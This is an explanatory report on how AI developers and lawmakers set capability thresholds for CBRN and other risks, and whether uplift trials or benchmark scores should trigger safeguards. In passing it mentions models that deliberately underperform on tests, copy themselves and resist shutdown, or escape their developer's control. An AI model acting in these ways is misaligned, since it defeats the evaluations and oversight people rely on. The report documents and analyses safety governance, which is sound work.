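# Capability thresholds for AI safeguards: how they are chosen, and whether human uplift or benchmark scores should trigger them

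## What is a capability threshold, and what does it trigger?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model must get stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced models set out these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a capable model, such as filtering its outputs, checking who may use it, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) from theft. The most common thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

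ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, into effect on 19 September. Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials, with stricter rules at each step up in capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, with four grades of risk from low to critical, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, they agreed to state when they would consider a severe risk intolerable and, in the most extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep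 its risks below that point. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### From threat to safeguard

These policies share a conditional form, which the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes in its primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. A developer has to take four steps to get from a worry to a safeguard, shown here with a hypothetical model called Larch.

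Larch's developer begins with a threat model, a specific account of who could use a model to cause which harm, and by what steps. Suppose the developer worries about a small group with some money and basic scientific training that wants to produce a biological weapon. The specialists it consults believe that such a group mainly lacks an expert adviser. If Larch could fill that role, many more people could attempt this. This hypothesis may be wrong. The Carnegie Endowment describes a way to test it before any dangerous model exists. Researchers give some volunteers a chat line to a human expert and others none, then see at which points in the work the expert's advice makes a difference.

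The developer derives the threshold from the threat model. Larch crosses it if its advice could give such a group a substantial chance of success. Whether it does depends largely on the people using it, including who they are and what they could already do, and on how large a chance counts as "substantial".

The developer then evaluates the model. Nobody can test the threshold directly, because that would mean making a weapon, so the developer gathers indirect evidence and decides what it will accept as sufficient. The trigger is the evidence or decision rule by which it declares a threshold crossed. Most developers start with tests that are strictly easier than the task they fear. If Larch answers biology questions worse than a person working without an advanced model, it would probably be a poor substitute for an expert. The developer then has grounds for a rule-out, a finding strong enough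 to conclude that the model is below the threshold. A high score is much harder to interpret, because Larch may pass the easier test and still be unable to do the feared task. Since all such tests are approximations, a developer can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

If the developer decides that Larch has crossed the threshold, the Carnegie Endowment's version of the commitment allows it to release Larch only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can do neither, it should not release or keep the model. The early frameworks differed in how firmly they tied safeguards to the threshold. Anthropic attached a set of measures to each safety level and committed to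 pausing if it could not meet them. OpenAI graded a model before and after safeguards, and allowed release only if the second grade was "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind's first framework let the company choose safeguards case by case.

Experts see weaknesses at several of these steps. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists from government, industry, academia and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that the lack of accepted threat models makes capability thresholds hard to set (1.06), that the limits of current evaluations make them hard to set and to check (1.21), and that it is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability (1.13). The survey was conducted in September and October 2024, when only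 a few companies had published frameworks.

### Four places to draw the line

A developer can base a threshold on something other than a capability. The same worry about Larch can be written as four kinds of threshold, shown here with invented wording and numbers.

| Kind of threshold | What the developer fixes in advance | How it might read for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The amount of computation that goes into training | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations |
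| Capability | An ability of the model | Larch can guide a novice through the production of a biological weapon |
| Outcome | A harmful result and the scenarios that lead to it | Larch would enable an attack that a small unskilled group could not otherwise carry out |
| Risk | The highest likelihood and severity of harm that it will accept | Larch raises the yearly chance of an attack with 1,000 deaths by more than one in 100,000 |

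Compute is the easiest of the four to measure, and developers can estimate it before training begins, so lawmakers have used it. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. But compute is a crude measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, notes that better algorithms now let developers build a risky system with less compute than they once expected to need. A compute threshold may therefore miss small models with harmful abilities and make evaluators spend time on many large models that have only harmless ones. The Forum accepts compute as a first filter at best.

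In their survey, Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk (1.20). Respondents disagreed more about whether any threshold should refer to compute than about any other statement. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute even to select models for closer study (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79).

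A risk threshold, by contrast, is defined directly by what people care about, the probability and size of a harm. Other industries already use such thresholds. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they can draw on long records and well-understood ways for an aircraft to fail. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers have no comparable history and that their systems may fail in ways nobody has seen before. The survey's respondents shared the concern about unreliable estimates (1.23) and were more worried that companies would play down risks to stay under the threshold (1.44). They averaged zero on whether a model above a risk threshold should face a strict ban on release.

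Outcome thresholds are a newer attempt to stay tied to real harm without estimating risk numerically. Under this approach, which Meta adopted in February 2025, a developer starts from a catastrophic outcome, identifies scenarios that would be sufficient to produce it, and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable any of them. The scenarios can stay the same as models change. The approach also suits abilities that are useful for both medicine and weapons, because the threshold is defined by the harmful use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the difficulty is writing scenarios that are both comprehensive and realistic, and then testing a model against them.

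Most developers base their thresholds on capability, which the Forum acknowledges is a compromise. A model's abilities are more closely tied to harm than the number of operations used to train it, and they are easier to measure than the probability of a disaster. But a capability threshold doesn't account for how people will use the model after release. Larch has the same abilities whether it is available to fifty vetted laboratories or to the whole public, yet the risk is clearly different.

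Support for capability thresholds extends well beyond the developers the Forum represents, who might be expected to favour a measure they can apply themselves. Only about a fifth of the survey's respondents worked in the private sector, and the group as a whole endorsed capability thresholds (1.13) far more strongly than compute thresholds (0.28). It also agreed that capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs further safeguards (1.21). Schuett and colleagues concede that their questions may have nudged respondents towards seeing thresholds as desirable.

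Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold as an ability together with the safeguards adequate for it, but other practitioners use the term for the ability alone and treat the safeguards as the response. The narrower meaning is more useful because whether Larch can do something and what its developer should do about it are separate questions with separate evidence. Some experts also use the term "red lines" for abilities that no safeguard would make acceptable.

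### A cooking exam and a dinner

A capability threshold is only as useful as the evidence that a model has reached it. The main kinds of evidence are easier to compare using a harmless skill as an example, so suppose that Larch's developer wants to know whether the model is good at cooking.

The developer could give Larch an exam of several hundred questions on oven temperatures, substitute ingredients and curdled sauces, with an answer key. Such an exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which a model gets a score without a human user. The developer can run it quickly and cheaply, and can give next year's model the same questions.

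Or it could test whether beginners cook a better dinner with Larch's help. It recruits a hundred people who cannot cook, randomly assigns half to work with Larch, gives the other half cookbooks and a search engine, and asks judges to taste the results without knowing which group made them. This experiment is an uplift trial. The participants are novices, people with no expert training in the field being tested. The cookbooks and search engine are the baseline, the tools available to people without the model. The difference between the two groups' results is the human uplift, the increase in what people can achieve with access to the model.

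Larch's exam score can overstate or understate how much Larch helps a beginner cook dinner. Larch may be able to explain exactly why a sauce curdles but fail to help because the beginner doesn't think to mention that the pan was smoking. Larch may also do only moderately well on the exam and still catch the one mistake that spoils most first attempts.

A developer's choice of baseline can change how useful a model appears. Larch will seem more useful compared with having no reference material than with a good cookbook, and may seem to add very little compared with last year's chatbot. In 2023, Anthropic used search engines and textbooks as its baseline. It deliberately left out other companies' language models, reasoning that a dangerous model elsewhere does not make one's own acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related dilemma over time. If developers compare each new model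 with the tools available at its release, its advantage can appear constant or even shrink while its absolute ability rises to a dangerous level. If they fix the baseline at a particular year, the comparison gradually stops reflecting the tools people have.

Material uplift is uplift large enough to count as crossing a threshold. If the judges give the dinners cooked with Larch an average of 6.5 out of 10, and the others 6, someone has to decide whether that half-point difference is large enough. The frameworks use words like "significant" and "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that this leaves each developer to its own judgement and makes results hard to compare between companies.

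The results of both kinds of test also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing power. A tester who gives Larch one hurried attempt, with no chance to look anything up, will underestimate what it can do. If the skill is dangerous, Larch will then look safer than it is. Safety training can have the same effect, since a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that can't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains that some developers therefore keep versions with weaker refusals for testing only. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, since it may repeat answers from memory if the questions were in its training data.

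The Carnegie Endowment describes an ideal experiment, in which novices with and without a model would try to produce and release a weapon, but dismisses it as impractical. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties, but even these studies are slow and expensive, and in 2024 most testing relied on simpler question sets. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that saves effort. A developer first compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests the new model for the particular skills whose absence holds attackers back. It simulates a large part of the threat, often with human participants, only if the model has those skills. The Forum adds that in practice these stages overlap and companies adapt them to each case.

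Anthropic's first policy used human uplift as the trigger for misuse and a benchmark score as the trigger for autonomous behaviour. For misuse, a model reached the higher level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe beyond what search engines and textbooks allow. For autonomous behaviour, the policy set a mark of 50% aggregate success on a list of tasks that the model attempts by itself. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed more strongly that threat models should inform capability thresholds (1.05) than that uplift studies should (0.61).

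Suppose a hypothetical AI model, Larch, answers biology questions better than most specialists do, but nobody has yet measured what a novice can achieve with it. Its developer can impose the safeguards based on the score, but this might restrict a model that would not have helped any attacker. The developer can instead wait for a trial, but the trial would be expensive and might not give a clear result, and the release date is approaching. Which evidence should trigger the safeguards, and in which fields, if any, could measured uplift replace the benchmark score?

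## Which thresholds are in force, and who set them?

Most of the chemical and biological thresholds in force describe help that a model gives to a person, so human uplift would be the natural evidence that a model has reached one. But the developers do not state how much help would reach the threshold. The EU and several US states now expect developers to have thresholds, but let the companies set the level.

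This section compares six developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and xAI. METR's list of twelve also includes policies by Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) found that the frameworks share common ground but differ in their risks, threat models and thresholds. The policies also change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026.

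### Anthropic's two thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. The threshold doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the help or how much help would be significant.

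The threshold for novel weapons is more specific. It covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for expertise whose scarcity now limits their development. Anthropic's footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. With only the best AI models of 2023, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.

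This second threshold compares the model with a human specialist, so an ordinary uplift trial would not show whether a model has crossed it. A team might do much better with the model than with a search engine and still need the specialist. A more direct test would give some teams the model and others an expert adviser, much as the Carnegie Endowment suggested for testing threat models. Such a trial would be very hard to staff because there are only a few hundred suitable advisers in the world.

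Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, "to better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025 it had added a level for models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. That level depended on how much a programme gained, and a capable programme can gain a good deal from a model that merely saves it time. A model now meets the threshold if it removes the need to recruit a rare specialist. Some of this change may date from the full rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

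The new wording fits a threat model better because it specifies the obstacle. It also means a model could give skilled teams substantial help and remain below the threshold.

Crossing either threshold has milder consequences for Anthropic than its 2023 policy would suggest. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the whole industry. For known weapons, it commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections (ASL-3). These include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous exchanges), vetted exemptions for trusted users, and controls against theft of the weights. For novel weapons, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers.

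For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry meet a stricter standard, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. It does not promise to meet these recommendations if its competitors do not. In its commitments about competitors, Anthropic promises to delay only "highly capable" models, a term it ties to its threshold for automated research, though it remains free to pause in other cases.

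Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to the thresholds. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The officer approves individual releases and decides how to interpret the policy where it is unclear. Until October 2024, Anthropic also expected its board to approve in advance the tests for whether a model has reached a threshold, but it dropped this plan because its most accurate tests changed too often. Staff therefore have much more control over the evidence than over the wording of the thresholds, which the board must approve.

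Outsiders have some influence over how Anthropic applies the policy. External reviewers can publicly dispute the reasoning in its risk reports, where it assesses the dangers of its models. A third party separately checks each year only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

### OpenAI's wording in two documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dates from 15 April 2025. It has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical.

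A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what novices could get with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or it can complete the whole process of making a known or novel biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to suitable equipment. An uplift trial could provide evidence about the first but not the second, because in the second the model does the work without a person to assist.

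OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model to outsiders, and strong security while it develops one. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI prioritizes tests of biological ability and uses them as indicators for the whole category, because biological weapons could do more harm. This makes it easier to miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology. Nuclear and radiological weapons have no threshold yet and remain a subject of research.

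In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules. It sorts CBRN risks into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. But its threshold for severe harm is much lower. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

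OpenAI describes the tiers as quantifying capability against measures of uplift, but none of them specifies an amount of uplift. The examples show that the difference between tiers can be small. A Tier 1 model may give step-by-step guidance and help users correct common failures. A Tier 2 model gives accurate, detailed information that suits the context, resembles what an expert would say in person, and would be hard for a non-specialist to find elsewhere. Someone has to judge when guidance is good enough to count as expert.

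At OpenAI, that judgement goes through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders that reviews and approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI also decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, then weighs the results alongside expert testing and other evidence.

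OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It does not appear to have published a replacement by the start of December, so the April 2025 wording is still the one to go by. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its "foundation" when it published the legal document in May. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage from training to release, involving the same advisory group and board committee.

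### Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind builds its *Frontier Safety Framework* around Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model, without added safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the September 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale.

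That wording requires that people perform better on a task and that the improvement raise the expected harm, which depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. A laboratory trial can inform this estimate, but it can't measure how many people would try. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level.

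Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Flynn and colleagues explain that these are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. Some domains therefore now have two thresholds, and the lower one prompts closer attention before the most serious risks arise.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets its CBRN threshold at expert-level, interactive instruction that gives "material uplift" beyond other public research and tools. The instruction must enable someone without expertise in the subject to "reliably" produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research, as quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), concerns systems that could fully automate the development of models posing severe risks, including faster development of CBRN weapons.

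Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), since revised, shows how the outcome approach treats uplift. One outcome it covered was the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. The framework classed a model as high risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario for such an outcome but did not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta would not release such a model. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out the scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk, the framework classed it as critical risk and Meta would stop development.

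xAI took a different course in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). For malicious use, it set itself a numerical condition for release: its system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. The figure is easy to check once xAI has chosen the queries. But it measures how often the safeguards let something through, and would be the same for a brilliant model and a useless one that refused equally often. It cannot establish whether a model needs those safeguards in the first place.

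### The words that carry the weight

The table sorts the main threshold wordings by the evidence needed to show that a model has crossed the threshold. The entries for Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and xAI give their 2025 wordings.

| Developer and threshold | What it describes | Baseline | Words that decide the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Help to people with basic technical training | None stated | "significantly", "serious potential" |
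| Anthropic, novel weapons | Help to a well-funded team, in place of a specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute" |
| OpenAI, High | Help to people with basic technical training | Tools of 2021 | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, Critical, first route | Help to an expert | None stated | "enable", "highly dangerous" |
| OpenAI, Critical, second route | Ability of the model with equipment | None needed | "without human intervention" |
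| Google DeepMind, CBRN level | Help to people with low to medium resources, and the expected harm | Set through reference scenarios | "uplift", "severe scale" |
| Amazon, CBRN | Help to a non-expert | Other public research and tools | "material", "reliably" |
| Meta, critical risk | Help that makes a scenario possible | What people can do without the model | "uniquely enable" |
| xAI, malicious use | Test score of the system with its safeguards | None needed | Fewer than 1 in 20, on queries xAI selects |

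No developer in the table waits for an observed real-world effect before declaring a chemical or biological threshold crossed, because that effect would be an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI do use observed effects in their thresholds for AI research, where the company would see progress speed up before it led to a disaster.

Because the wording in the last column differs, the same evidence can put a model over one company's threshold but not another's. In a hypothetical trial, 2% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task of suitable difficulty without a model, and 20% complete it with one. The model makes success ten times as likely, which most people would call significant help, but four in five novices still fail, so it does not enable them to succeed reliably. Such a model could cross Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and stay under Amazon's. Amazon's use of "reliably" looks too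 lenient to me if many people might try, because one success in five attempts would still be catastrophic.

"Significantly" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the ratio between the groups' success rates, the difference in percentage points, or a statistical test of whether the difference is more than chance. A rise from one success in 1,000 to two doubles the rate but adds only a tenth of a percentage point. With enough participants, a statistical test could detect even a very small difference. None of these measures shows whether the difference matters, which depends on the harm that each additional success could cause.

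The companies' different baselines also lead to different results. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT, so its comparison group would have no modern chatbot. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is 2023, so its comparison group can use the best models available then. If those models already helped a little, a new model will show a larger gain against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's. Amazon names no year, so its baseline rises as other companies release better tools, which can hide growth in a model's absolute ability.

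The thresholds also differ, though less, in what the person must be able to do. Anthropic's and Amazon's require the ability to deploy the weapon, while OpenAI's High threshold requires only the ability to create it, so a model would reach OpenAI's threshold sooner, other things being equal.

### What the law requires

The EU prescribes the form of a threshold in the most detail. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, based on model capabilities, for each systemic risk it identifies. At least one tier must be one that its model has not yet reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer may use other criteria. It must also explain how it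 decides whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin for error.

The developer still chooses where each tier begins. The Code lists CBRN weapons as a risk every signatory must consider, but it does not set how much uplift a novice may receive. The developer submits its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question its choices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act applies to all six companies.

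A template by METR (2025) shows how much the Code leaves open. METR based it mainly on the Code and partly on Californian law, and included example wording and blank sections for a company to complete. In an earlier copy, METR defines an unacceptable tier as one at which the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures, which is circular until the developer fills in a level. METR warns that it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

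OpenAI used this freedom in its May 2026 document, setting three tiers each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has not yet set any for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk the Code names, because it says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions might make that reasoning fail.

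California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists several ways a model could do so, including by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

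These figures set the size of the harm but not how likely it must be. A one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths and a one-in-ten chance both meet the size requirement, and are distinguished only by the phrase "foreseeable and material". The developer therefore chooses the capability threshold and, in practice, largely decides what probability of harm it reflects. SB 53 doesn't specify how strict the threshold must be, but the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. The developer may later change the threshold, but must publish the new version and justify the change.

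New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it too relies on frameworks that developers write. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. All three state laws could give way to the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would bring the subject of these laws under federal control.

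### Proposals for a common level

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to write plans for severe risks and submit to review by independent organisations. Its obligations would depend on what a system can do. By November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

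Developers have also made proposals. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on AI security. Anthropic later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law firm's summary does not list chemical weapons, which Anthropic includes in its own thresholds.

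Anthropic's draft, which is private and at an early stage, would require the Department of Commerce to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. This would give a public body the final decision in individual cases, which neither SB 53 nor the companies' frameworks do. But the court would be deciding whether a disaster was foreseeable and near, and developers would normally want safeguards in place well before then.

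The federal government already has some kind of standard for testing new models, but the public cannot see it. The June order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration completed a framework for the tests by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or disclose whether a company had taken part. Any threshold in the framework could influence a release without outside researchers being able to dispute where it was set.

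In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed a more open alternative, a common government hazard scale for comparing different companies' models. The proposal's sponsorship is uncertain. On 19 November, three members of the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of broad AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The hazard scale may be part of that outline, but this is unconfirmed, and an outline has no legal force.

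A common scale would take the choice of level away from the companies whose products depend on it. It would also remove some of the differences in the table, such as one company comparing with 2021 and another with 2023. The officials who wrote the scale would still have to decide how many additional successes by novices make a model hazardous, and whether a benchmark score could replace that number when no trial had measured it.

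## By what criteria should a threshold be chosen?

The soundest way to set a capability threshold is to decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out what level of capability would create more risk than that. Nobody can yet do this with much precision, because the answer depends on how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed without AI, and there is little data on either. Developers have instead published criteria for deciding which dangers need a threshold, and have mostly relied on expert judgement to set the level.

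### Which dangers qualify

OpenAI sets thresholds for an area of ability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could reach the scale that the framework covers, such as thousands of deaths.
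- **Net new:** The same kind of attacker could not achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to stop or repair it.

The net-new criterion is the closest to human uplift because it compares what people can do with and without advanced AI. An outcome that a state laboratory could already achieve still counts as new if a model enables a small group to achieve it.

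The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four similar features: added risk compared with existing tools, severity and scale, a credible path to extreme harm, and harm that is fast or irreversible. It leaves out measurability, which is defensible because measurability depends on the state of testing and not on the danger. OpenAI has a practical reason to include it, since a threshold that nobody can test will never trigger a safeguard. But requiring measurability means that a serious risk can go without a threshold simply because research on it is at an early stage.

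OpenAI places some of these risks in "research categories", for which it develops threat models and tests. These categories include nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI has already set responses for some of them. For example, if a model may be deliberately underperforming on tests, OpenAI will either find a way around the problem or assume a conservative upper limit for the model's true ability.

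In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the five criteria cover only harms that someone can name and measure in advance. OpenAI's 2023 framework included "unknown unknowns" as a separate risk category. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would revise the framework once such a risk became known, which Mowshowitz thinks defeats the purpose. He expects a sufficiently capable model to find routes to harm that its developer did not foresee, so he thinks it is hopeless to defend only against moves the developer can describe in detail.

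No capability threshold can fully answer this objection, because a developer has to name an ability before setting a threshold for it. Developers can still search for dangers that are not yet on their lists, but few have promised to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria. No company scored above 10% for committing to a process for finding new kinds of risk. In its later framework of April 2026, Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other areas could pose severe risks, but describes the search only in general terms.

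Mowshowitz's main example is persuasion, which OpenAI graded in 2023 and dropped in 2025. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions across society and that the risk did not fit its criteria. Mowshowitz could find only one criterion to justify the exclusion, that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". He accepts part of the reasoning behind it, that a developer has less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can repair it after it starts. But people persuaded by a model may no longer want to undo the effect, so a harm that is reversible in principle may persist.

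Google DeepMind weighed similar considerations but kept a threshold, an exploratory critical level for harmful manipulation. It treats the slower pace of the harm and the possibility of social defences as reasons not to require very costly security. This is a better use of the criterion, because speed and reversibility affect how strong the safeguards should be, but a company that uses them to exclude a risk altogether has no set point at which to reconsider.

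None of the five criteria determines the level of a threshold, and a developer could adopt all five and still set its threshold almost anywhere. They explain why OpenAI tracks biological weapons, but not why it set the threshold at "meaningful" help for novices.

### From acceptable risk to a level of ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer could derive a capability threshold. The developer would first set a risk threshold, then map the ways a model could lead to harm, and then identify the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold.

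Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, add safeguards to the calculation. The risk a developer accepts and the model's ability determine the minimum strength of the safeguards. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, needs the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods.

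A simpler calculation, also with invented numbers, shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that N groups attempt a biological attack each year, and that each has a probability p of succeeding without AI. A model multiplies this probability by m. There would be N × p successful attacks a year without the model and N × p × m with it, so the number of attacks that the model adds each year is:

N × p × (m − 1)

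Suppose ten groups attempt an attack each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and society will accept at most 0.01 added successful attacks a year, or one per century. If a model multiplies each group's chance of success by m, it adds 10 × 0.001 × (m − 1) successful attacks a year, which reaches the limit of 0.01 when m = 2. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the model doubles an attacker's chance of success. The table shows what happens if the chance without AI is higher or lower.

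| Chance of success without the model (p) | Largest acceptable multiple (m) | Chance of success at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 0.11% |

The acceptable risk and the number of attempts are the same in every row, but a model that triples an attacker's chance of success is over the threshold in the first two rows and well under it in the third. Analysts have few past incidents to estimate p from, so they must rely on modelling and expert judgement. A developer that wanted to keep a model under the threshold could choose a low estimate, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack so that no single assessor controls the result.

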